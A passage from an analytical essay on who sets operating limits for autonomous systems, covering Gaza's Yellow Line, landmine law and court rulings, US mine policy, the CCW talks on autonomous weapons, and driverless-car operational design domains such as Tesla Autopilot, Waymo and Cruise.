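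The ceasefire of October 2025 replaced the unmarked areas with a single, much larger area. Israeli forces withdrew to the Yellow Line, which left them holding a little over half of Gaza, and began marking it with yellow concrete blocks. Israel Katz, the defence minister, warned that the army would fire on anyone who tried to cross. Soldiers hold the line, and it is more like a military front than a row of sentry guns. But marking it addressed the earlier complaint that residents could not see the boundary.

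The boundary moved despite the blocks. In July 2026 residents and Hamas officials said that Israel had moved the blocks forward and driven more people from their homes, according to *Gazans uprooted as Israel expands ‘yellow line’ military zone* (South China Morning Post, 2026). *Gaza’s 'yellow line' moves west into city neighborhood* (Halabi and Ben Kimon, 2026) cites photographs of the barriers near Salah al-Din Road in Gaza City. Assem Dawla, a resident of the Zeitoun district, told Asharq Al-Awsat that his family was having to leave a shelter for the seventh or eighth time since the war began (*Israel’s Yellow Line, a Shifting Edge of War Pushing Gazans from Home*, 2026). By October the army controlled about 64 per cent of Gaza, according to *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say* (Ben Kimon and Halabi, 2026), which describes the advance as part of a shift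 in Israeli strategy since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 towards holding territory to keep threats away from Israeli communities.

A physical marker is supposed to be harder to move than a line in a computer, partly because neighbours can see it being moved. In Gaza, neighbours photographed the move and told reporters, but this did not stop the advance. The stated purpose, as in Iraq, was to protect the side that drew the line. That purpose did not depend on whether the added ground was empty, and Dawla's family was living on its edge.

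### Mines and the rules for fencing them

A landmine fits the definition of an autonomous weapon because, once armed, it attacks whoever sets it off without a human approving the particular explosion. It detects a target only by pressure on a plate or wire. Armies used mines long before they had computers, so there is a long record of what happens when a weapon like this depends on its surroundings to keep the wrong people away. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that new use and production of mines contributed to killing or injuring at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

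Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to the UN convention on conventional weapons, allows anti-personnel mines that stay active indefinitely only inside an area with a marked perimeter. The markings must be durable and visible to someone about to enter. Military personnel must monitor the area, and fencing or other means must effectively exclude civilians. The state must record where the mines are. It must also clear them before abandoning the area, unless it hands the ground to another state that accepts responsibility for it. These rules come close to a written version of premise 3. Unlike the American firing directives in Vietnam, they require somebody to keep checking that the area is empty.

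The perimeter requirement has two exceptions. A force that loses the ground to an enemy attack need not keep guarding it, so the protection can lapse when the fighting is worst. A state may also leave out the fence if its mines destroy themselves. The protocol requires at least 90 per cent of these mines to do so within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. A time limit then replaces the physical boundary. This makes the ground much safer for a shepherd who crosses it in the second year, but it may be more dangerous in the second week because no fence is required.

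### The East German border and a boy's sheep

Even a well-marked minefield can be unlawful. Between 1961 and 1989 East Germany mined parts of its border with West Germany. On some of the fences it also mounted fragmentation mines, which people called automatic guns, that went off when someone touched a trip wire. The mines and border guards' bullets killed many people trying to cross.

Klaus-Dieter Baumgarten, the former commander of the border troops, defended the system before the UN Human Rights Committee after a court in reunified Germany convicted him. He argued that the mines lay only in military exclusion zones, clearly marked by warning signs, and that high fences kept anyone from entering by accident. He said that people who tried to cross knew the danger, and that the mines were a precaution against a NATO attack and had not been laid to kill people.

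Most of the factual claims may well be true. As Brehm points out, the killing was geographically bounded, and the state had told the population where the limits were. The system would have passed an inspection under premise 4. But the European Court of Human Rights rejected former East German leaders' complaint about their convictions in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001). It held that the mines, with their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", and the guards' orders to protect the border at all costs flagrantly infringed fundamental rights. The force that caused the deaths was not absolutely necessary, since the people killed threatened nobody, and keeping almost an entire population inside the country could not be necessary for the state's security.

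The signs and fences cited in Baumgarten's defence would protect people who had no wish to enter the strip, but many East Germans badly wanted to enter it because it was the way out. A declared context is safe only if the people it endangers can reasonably stay away, and that is no longer true when the state itself has closed every other exit. An engineer could not have discovered this by testing the mines.

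*Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey* (2006) is closer to an honest mistake. Turkish forces had laid mines around their post to protect it from attack, fenced the area, put up signs and warned the nearby village. A boy, Erkan Erol, followed his sheep into the minefield and lost a leg. The Court accepted that the mines had a legitimate purpose and that nobody had meant to endanger him, but still found that Turkey had violated his right to life. The precautions were "clearly insufficient" to keep civilians out, above all because the army had put the minefield on the village's grazing land.

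Brehm concludes from this case that a state whose weapon will attack anyone who enters an area must effectively keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill. A pressure mine cannot distinguish a boy from a raider, so the state must keep out nearly everybody, and a fence that stops most people is not enough. She cautions that the judgment is weaker as a precedent because the Court cited a treaty that did not exist when the boy was hurt. But the Court ruled similarly in *Albekov v. Russia* (2008). Russia denied having laid the mines near a Chechen village but knew they were there, so it had to find and disarm them, or else mark and seal off the area and warn the villagers thoroughly.

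Brehm argues that, outside combat, a human must take an active part in every use of force, which would rule out nearly all automated kill zones along borders. This goes further than the judgments. In the Erol case, the Court objected only to the failure to keep people away from the mines around a military post, not to the mines themselves, and Brehm accepts that human rights law does not completely rule out such zones. She allows more in war, where an army may attack enemy soldiers because of their status. A gun with a short range, running for a limited time, might lawfully target anything with the shape and heat of an enemy tank. She is much more doubtful when the target is a human shape, for the reasons the demilitarised zone illustrates.

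### The Korean exception in American policy

For years the United States confined its use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. President Clinton was an early champion of a treaty to ban them, but the country never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty because it said it still needed mines in Korea, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. In 2014 President Obama prohibited American forces from using them anywhere outside the peninsula. DVIDS, a US military news service, reported the official reasons for the exception as the commitment to defend South Korea and the peninsula's "unique circumstances". Those are reasons of military need. The government did not claim that mines would do little harm in Korea, so the exception never really rested on premise 1.

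In January 2020 the White House announced that President Trump had cancelled the Korean limit, saying it could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage" in a conflict. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in each region, could then decide whether to use mines. President Biden restored the limit in June 2022. According to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, his policy also barred the United States from transferring anti-personnel mines, except for purposes such as destroying them or training people to clear them. But late in 2024 his administration sent such mines to Ukraine and described this as a limited exception. It approved a second batch twelve days after the first.

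On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War (2025) memo that ended the Korean limit again. He ordered a new policy within 90 days, with no geographic limits and with authority for combatant commanders to use mines. Interim rules, which took effect at once, let commanders authorise mines in major contingencies or "other exceptional circumstances" and require them to notify the secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. The rules of engagement for each operation now set any limits on where mines may go, replacing a public boundary that anyone could check on a map.

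The memo still limits American forces to mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that disables them, which is stricter than the protocol requires. This restriction is the best argument for lifting the geographic limit. Defence officials said in 2020 that the chance of a mine remaining active beyond its set period was 6 in a million, according to The Washington Times (2020). *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a *Washington Post* report reprinted in the Daily Herald, notes that ordnance experts have long disputed such figures and warned that these mines often fail. Even if the officials are right, the figure describes only how mines behave after their set period ends. Before anyone extended the permission from Korea to the world, premise 5 would require information about who will walk through a field in Europe or Africa while a mine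 is live, which the figure does not provide.

Every change since 2014 has come after the presidency passed to the other party. Each time, the government had changed its view of the military risk, and little suggests that new evidence about civilians prompted any of the decisions. Hegseth's closing assurance that commanders "can properly determine" when to use mines nearly repeats a sentence that Mark Esper, then defence secretary, wrote in 2020. FCNL, a Quaker lobby group, describes the 2025 memo as a return to the earlier position. The changes have had little practical effect so far, because American forces have made little use of anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. For the same reason, the Korean limit was under little pressure while it lasted.

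### When a machine replaces the soldier

A machine is easier to keep within set limits than a soldier is. Technicians can restrict a gun to a fixed arc, and Velez-Green stresses that it doesn't get tired or distracted. It also doesn't gradually stop following an inconvenient rule, as American units did over northern Iraq before the Black Hawk accident. It can record the time and direction of each shot, along with the camera's picture of the target. Without such records, the officers who investigated My Lai had to estimate the dead in one hamlet from testimony alone. If the army handed over the gun's log, an outsider could often tell whether the man between the fences was an intruder or was shot by accident.

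But a machine applies any declaration it receives, even a false one. A weapon that followed the wording of Britain's total exclusion zone would have attacked the Argentine merchant ships that British aircrews only warned off. The aircrews saw that the notice was broader than its purpose and acted on the purpose.

Soldiers can act far worse than their orders, as the killings in Vietnam show, but their judgment can help when a strip is wrongly declared empty. A sentry who sees a boy with sheep has reason to doubt the declaration, whereas a mine responds only to the boy's weight. An operator supervising a sentry gun could have the same doubt, which is a good reason to keep an operator. However, Velez-Green's main argument for letting the gun fire without approval is that operators could not keep up with waves of attackers or several intrusions at once. He would remove the pause for approval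 in exactly the conditions where a mistaken declaration would do most harm.

Replacing the guard also weakens the reason for shooting. A sentry may kill to save his own life, but Brehm argues that a key justification for deadly force is gone when a machine stands in his place and nobody on that side is in danger. The army can wait and find out who is there. The standard commentary on the Geneva Convention for prisoners of war similarly states that fire "may not be opened automatically," even when guards have grounds to shoot prisoners who cross the line around a camp.

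The European Court went further on the day it ruled on the East German leaders. In *K.-H. W. v. Germany*, it upheld the conviction of a former border guard who, at the age of 20, had followed orders and shot a man swimming towards West Berlin. The Court held that even a private soldier could not blindly obey orders that so flagrantly infringed human rights. A mine or a sentry gun cannot refuse to fire, so only the people who install it, and anyone who stays at the controls, can refuse. The installers have to do so before they know who will walk into the strip.

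## Who sets the limits in rules on autonomous weapons

The rules on mines require an army to fence or otherwise guard most of the ground it mines, and to clear it before leaving. No treaty yet sets comparable requirements for weapons that select targets with sensors and software. Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty to which the mine rules belong, and in September 2026 their experts agreed on a list of possible provisions. The main proposals would limit where an autonomous weapon may operate, for how long and against what, but in most cases the armed force using the weapon would choose these limits and could change them.

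### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war, first published its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* in October 2025. According to the paper, armed forces already restrict autonomous weapons a good deal, though they have used mines much less carefully. They typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of the weapons operate where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many cannot move, and almost all have a human operator who supervises them and can intervene.

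This is good evidence that deployers can confine autonomous weapons without a treaty requiring it. But armed forces can also drop limits they set themselves, and the ICRC sees a recent trend towards looser constraints on where forces use these weapons and against what. One of its examples is the loitering munition, which circles an area until it finds a target.

The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target and the duration, scale and geographic scope of each operation. Forces could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A human would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off, or in some cases the weapon would have to destroy or disable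 itself.

The argument for these limits is that the user does not pick the individual targets, so must make the judgement the law requires beforehand. The ICRC says the user must make this judgement by the time the weapon is activated, because it treats every strike as an attack that began then. The commander must consider every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. A commander could probably do this for a weapon that searches one stretch of desert road for tanks for 20 minutes, but a weapon that searched a whole province for two days would create too many possibilities to consider.

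The ban on targeting people leaves the deployer the least discretion. An autonomous weapon attacks when its sensors pick up something that matches a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. An engineer with access to the software could often tell whether a profile represents a person. The ban would make the gun in the fenced strip illegal, however carefully the army had checked that the strip was empty.

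The limit on types of target is nearly as firm. The ICRC would allow attacks only on military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. A civilian bus, for example, may be a target only while it carries soldiers, but a weapon activated during that time could still hit it after it goes back to carrying only civilians. Whether something is a tank doesn't depend on how the commander sees the battle, so the commander has less to misjudge and less room to stretch the category.

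The limits on duration, scale and area are less specific. The ICRC's summary of the proposals sets no maximum in hours or square kilometres, so users would decide how large an operation they can foresee. The condition that no civilians are present relies on the user even more, because it is premise 3 written as a rule. The ICRC expects "commanders and other users" to assess possible strikes, and they would rely on their own patrols, drones and intelligence. American commanders in Vietnam had orders to keep most populated areas out of their free-fire zones, but many farmers ended up inside the zones.

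### The experts' draft of December 2025

CCW member states gave the drafting to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was a provisionally agreed working draft. It prohibited outright the use of a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It put the limits on area, time and targets in a weaker paragraph, which listed measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control.

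Clause B of that paragraph required the people responsible for using the weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks it could make by itself. These are the right things to limit, but the clause did not specify the limits. An army could comply by choosing a strip 200 metres wide or a valley 20 kilometres long, provided it believed it could foresee what would happen there.

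Under clause C, states would ensure that the weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during an operation, without human intervention. If the computer in the fenced strip detected movement beyond the outer fence and extended its firing limits by 100 metres, that would breach the clause. If a lieutenant read the same sensor log and typed in the same new limits, the army would be complying, although the farmer beyond the fence would be in just as much danger. Clause C therefore supports premise 4, because it keeps the machine inside the context its users declared, but it does not support premise 5. It does ensure that a person made the change and can be asked why.

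Clause E, which went furthest, would have confined the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and restricted its targets to military objects, to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians. The clause did not specify who would define the perimeter, so in practice the deployer would, with no requirement to publish it or justify moving it. The restriction to military objects was more demanding, since it would have ruled out the gun in the strip, whose targets are people.

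Other parts of the GGE on LAWS draft covered changes and mistakes, but left them mainly to the deployer's own organisation. States would review modifications to an existing weapon that significantly affected how it selected targets or its likely effects. As with existing legal reviews, moving the gun to the edge of a village might not count as a modification. States would also need "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that might have broken the law, so the army would still decide whether the man it shot between the fences was an intruder or had been shot by mistake.

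### What changed in 2026

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft final report on 7 July, according to UNODA (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) responded in August with its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty, but objected that the draft no longer contained the restriction to military objectives by nature. It cited clause E of the December text as an earlier version of that restriction, although the clause used the looser phrase "military objects". The ICRC asked for the restriction back, together with a ban on weapons triggered by people. It warned that the text would otherwise be much less effective against the particular risks of autonomous weapons.

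The perimeter clause probably disappeared at the same time. The December text had five measures on human judgement and control, and the perimeter was in the fifth. The ICRC refers to four in the July draft, lettered (a) to (d). The chair could have moved the perimeter into another clause, but he did not mention restoring it when he listed his main changes on 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting.

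Losing the requirement to set a perimeter would matter less than losing the restriction on targets, because deployers would have drawn the perimeter themselves. Still, investigators can compare a written perimeter with the place where a weapon struck. A general duty to limit geographical scope is harder to check if nobody has to write the limit down.

The draft lost more text in the final week. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland said the text was already the minimum needed to move forward and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package, according to the United Nations transcript.

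The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. According to the record of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria also said that the result fell well below its expectations but that it still wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty.

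The definition of an autonomous weapon also gives the user some influence over whether the rules apply. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, the chair put the group's understanding of the definition on record before the report was adopted. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, so a state could not avoid the rules just by calling a weapon defensive. But the chair distinguished between a category of targets, from which the weapon itself picks what to attack, and a "specific group of targets" that the people planning the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon sent only against a specific group seems to fall outside the definition.

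A commander might send the same drone to attack six tanks that a patrol has just seen beside a bridge, or to attack any tank in the valley. On the chair's reading, the extra rules would cover the valley order but perhaps not the bridge order. That distinction makes sense if the patrol's report is a few minutes old. If it is a day old, the tanks may have gone and others may have arrived, and the drone would choose among whatever it found. The commander's description of the target would then determine whether the extra rules applied.

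### The American directive

The United States has had its own policy since 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon had to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commanders and operators intended. If it could not, it had to stop or ask the operator for further instructions. The 2012 version of this rule mentioned only time, not area.

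Like clause C, this requirement restrains the machine. It makes engineers build a weapon that does what its users intend, which is valuable because a weapon that strays from those intentions is dangerous to everyone. But the users' intentions set the boundary, and the rule does not stop users from widening them later. A commander who wanted the gun to cover another 100 metres could comply with the rule by clearly stating that intention.

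The directive's stronger check required two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces received it. These officials worked far from where the weapon would be used and didn't depend on the commander there for promotion, so they could judge it more independently than the unit using it, although they still belonged to the department that wanted it.

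The main exemption from this review was for weapons that defend ships, vehicles and fixed installations with people in them against sudden or massed attacks. An operator had to supervise the weapon, and it could not select people as targets. The Phalanx gun on a warship fits this description, but the gun in the strip does not. There is a good case for the exemption, because a crew facing a missile has only seconds to react, and the missile has nobody in it. In 2023 the department added an exemption for weapons protecting its uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A mistaken attack by one of these weapons could still kill someone, even though holding fire would risk only a machine.

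The deputy secretary of defence could also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Because the directive is the department's own policy, the secretary can rewrite it, as Hegseth did with the policy on mines. In December 2023 Congress passed a law requiring the secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any change, but the secretary doesn't need their consent to make one.

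### Whether existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding new rules in 2026. Russia said at the September meeting that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions imposed in advance. It accepted that humans must control the weapons, but wanted states to decide the "specific forms and methods" of control for themselves, according to the United Nations transcript.

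Türkiye joined the consensus on the experts' report only on the similar understanding that references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. According to the United Nations transcript from 4 September, Türkiye also said that paragraph 36(d) of the report does not rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". On this reading, a commander may authorise almost any parameters that existing law allows, and the weapon may then act on its own within them.

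The case for relying on existing law is stronger than its association with large arms producers might suggest. Commanders already answer for unlawful attacks, and the commander on the spot knows the situation in which a weapon will be used. Numerical limits set at a conference in Geneva would fit many situations badly. A one-hour limit on operation, for example, would be too short for a gun that has to guard a ship from missiles for a month and far too long for a weapon searching for trucks near a market.

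Commanders' local knowledge is a good reason to let them set an autonomous weapon's limits on time and distance, but not the types of target it may attack. Nobody needs local knowledge to follow a rule that the weapon may attack tanks but not people or buses. Existing law also does little to keep limits from gradually widening.

States that want a treaty worry about leaving each government to interpret the law alone. Austria argued in September that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law, and called for a protocol that would define which weapons are acceptable. By August more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty.

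However, making the rules binding would not by itself settle who draws the boundary. If a treaty kept the wording of clauses B and C but changed "should" to "must", an army would have to choose limits and build weapons that stayed within them. It could still choose broad limits and widen them whenever it liked, as long as a person made the change and the attacks remained lawful. The ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objectives by nature would have taken some choices away from deployers, but the July draft contained neither.

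### The November 2026 decision

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva for a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules on autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report. But the convention has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

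The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. The agreement commits states to working on rules, and the Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement. Campaigners considered it another delay, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was "moving faster than diplomacy".

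The decision did not settle whether the accord will be legally binding. The experts also still disagree about its content, including whether autonomous weapons may target people and which objects they may attack. Until states reach an agreement, each armed force can keep setting its own limits on area, time and targets, subject to existing law and any conditions its suppliers impose.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider negotiating outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty, according to The News International. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines took that route after 1996 and had a treaty within two years. The mine treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined.

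## Operational design domains for driverless vehicles

Some governments have set firmer limits on driverless cars than on weapons. In California, a company needs a state agency's approval before its driverless taxis can enter a new county. In Texas, a company can redraw its own map, and in October 2026 Tesla extended one of its maps in the shape of a rocket. Driverless cars operate among people, so their safety can't depend on an area being empty, as a gun's does in premise 1. It depends on Arkin's claim about room-clearing robots, that a machine will make few mistakes if its task is narrow enough. Cars are a good test of premise 5 because crashes are much easier to count than deaths in a war zone.

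### What the domain is and who writes it

SAE International is an engineering association whose terms many regulators use. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a car's operational design domain as the conditions under which its driving system is specifically designed to function. These include limits on place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. In one example, a vehicle works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. All the conditions must hold at once, so a car on the right street in the wrong weather is outside its domain.

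SAE also sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and correct it. A Level 3 car does all the driving until it asks a person to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over as long as it stays in its domain. A Level 5 car has no domain limits. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs its driverless taxis at Level 4, according to eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California*.

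The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's industry guide, *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020), confirms that the manufacturer writes the domain. SAE adds in a footnote that the choice of domain may reflect business considerations such as "revenue potential". A company might, for instance, leave out a suburb with few customers or include an airport because the fares are good. The manufacturer also assigns the automation level, which expresses what it designed the system to do. According to SAE, no practical set of tests could verify the level conclusively.

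A taxi service uses a geofence to limit where its cars drive. The app refuses trips that start or end outside it, and the route planner uses only the roads inside. Other limits depend on what the car's sensors detect. SAE's example is a motorway system that needs visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the system may carry on using a digital map or following the car ahead. If they stay faded, it alerts the driver to take over. An outsider could check from the car's log whether it crossed a geofence, but would find it harder to check whether the lane lines were visible enough.

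When a Level 4 car leaves its domain or breaks down, it has to bring itself to a stable stop, which SAE calls a "minimal risk condition". It may pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and call for help, or just stop in its lane. Unlike a sentry gun that switches itself off, a car that stops in its lane can still do harm, for example by blocking an ambulance.

### Autopilot: a domain without enforcement

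Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, shows the risk of describing a domain without enforcing it. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 miles per hour near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. Neither the driver nor Autopilot braked, and the driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot make rules, reported on the case in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Tesla had advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, such as motorways, where traffic does not cross. The road at Williston had crossings, but the car still let the driver switch Autopilot on. In 37 minutes of use, the system detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

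The car could have enforced the limit, because it already used satellite positioning, map data and its camera to identify the type of road it was on. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the inattention. It recommended that six manufacturers restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to develop a way to verify that the manufacturers had done so.

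By February 2021 the NTSB had rated the other five manufacturers' responses acceptable, but not Tesla's. Tesla had replied that domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", according to NTSB (2021). NHTSA said it did not currently plan to develop a verification method and would use its enforcement powers if a system failed to perform as designed.

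Tesla's answer has some merit, because at Level 2 a person is driving and may know the road well. But it makes each driver the deployer for the length of a trip, responsible for premises 3 and 4. A driver who has used Autopilot safely on a country road for a month has good evidence that it can follow the lane there, but almost none about what it does when a truck crosses in front, which Tesla's engineers knew much more about.

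On 1 March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot, travelling at 69 miles per hour, drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) reports that the Tesla's driver died. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) notes that about 34 intersections and private driveways joined the road along the five-mile stretch where the crash happened. The NTSB again listed the truck driver's mistake first, but this time it also named NHTSA's failure to develop a method of verification as a contributing cause.

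NHTSA later reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use, and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. It concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars for a software update meant to improve the warnings and reduce confusion about which mode was on. Four months later, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had crashed too. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. The inquiry was to cover use "in environments the system is not designed for", which the NTSB had complained about after Williston.

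By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or nearly 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure shows how many cars have the new software, not whether drivers now use Autopilot only on the roads it was designed for. Not every Tesla crash is evidence against the software. Federal investigators found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash in June 2026 had pressed the accelerator to the floor, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

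### Permits in California

Two agencies share the decision in California, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether automated cars may use public roads. The manufacturer must state its domain when applying, and the DMV must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. To extend the area, the manufacturer must apply again and wait for approval. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may charge passengers for driverless rides. Waymo has gone through these steps four times.

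| Area added | DMV approval | Commission approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| Further parts of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

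The last extension was by far the largest. Until then, Waymo could operate only on the Peninsula and in San José in the north, and mainly within the Los Angeles city limits in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Mass Transit, a trade magazine, lists Alameda, Contra Costa, Marin, Napa, Sonoma and Solano among the counties added. The permit sets only an outer limit, and Waymo decides when to start serving each place inside it.

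According to Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), only the areas in the domain changed. But the DMV decision that approved the new areas also approved a second type of vehicle, the Ojai. Most of Waymo's experience came from driving Jaguars in the old areas.

Outsiders can object, but only within narrow limits. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco as an example. It also argued that cities should have a say in whether the service comes to them. The commission's staff ruled both points out of scope. They said they were reviewing only Waymo's passenger safety plan, and that road safety was a matter for the DMV, which had approved the extension before the protest. Before approving the plan, the staff did ask Waymo for more information on major disruptions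 and on how it stops children from riding alone.

The DMV can also withdraw a permit, as it did with Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023, the commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, on the same day it approved Waymo's service. Eight days later, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet in the city. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of another Cruise taxi, which struck her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 6 metres.

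The taxi was inside its approved domain, so a perfectly placed boundary would not have helped her. It pulled over, as a Level 4 car does after a failure in SAE's examples, and this made her injuries worse. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. The suspension took effect immediately, and Cruise soon stopped its driverless service in every other city. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

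The Cruise case supports the permit system, because the DMV, an outside authority, stopped the deployer within about three weeks of a serious injury. No outside authority similarly stopped the governments that supervised the free-fire zones or the no-fly zones. But the DMV depended on Cruise for the video, just as an inspector of the fenced strip would depend on the army for the gun's log.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses that weakness by making it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information. Under the Act, the transport secretary authorises each type of self-driving vehicle for particular places and circumstances, and can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has planned to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027, and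 to issue permits for pilot passenger services from 2026.

The United Nations has already widened its rules on automated driving once. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads without pedestrians or cyclists. It first limited them to 60 kilometres per hour, roughly the speed of a traffic jam. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130, at which a car has more than four times as much kinetic energy as it has at 60. The UN forum that adopted the regulation scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader one for automated driving. Under the draft, the manufacturer would still describe its own domain, but would have to support it with a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) for an authority to audit.

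### Tesla's taxi service redraws its own map

Tesla began carrying passengers in its driverless taxi service in June 2025, in a small part of central Austin, Texas, with an employee in each car. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires companies that run driverless cars to hold a state authorisation. Companies support their applications largely with their own statements, and do not need approval for each new district.

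Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin without an employee on board early in 2026, when its service area there was about 272 square miles. The area grew to 443 square miles in November and to 689 less than a month later, at the start of December, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Across all its cities, the fleet had passed 10 million miles and was adding about 230,000 a day, nearly three times the rate of six weeks before. Tesla had added the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals, in September and had registered more than 1,000 in Texas by December.

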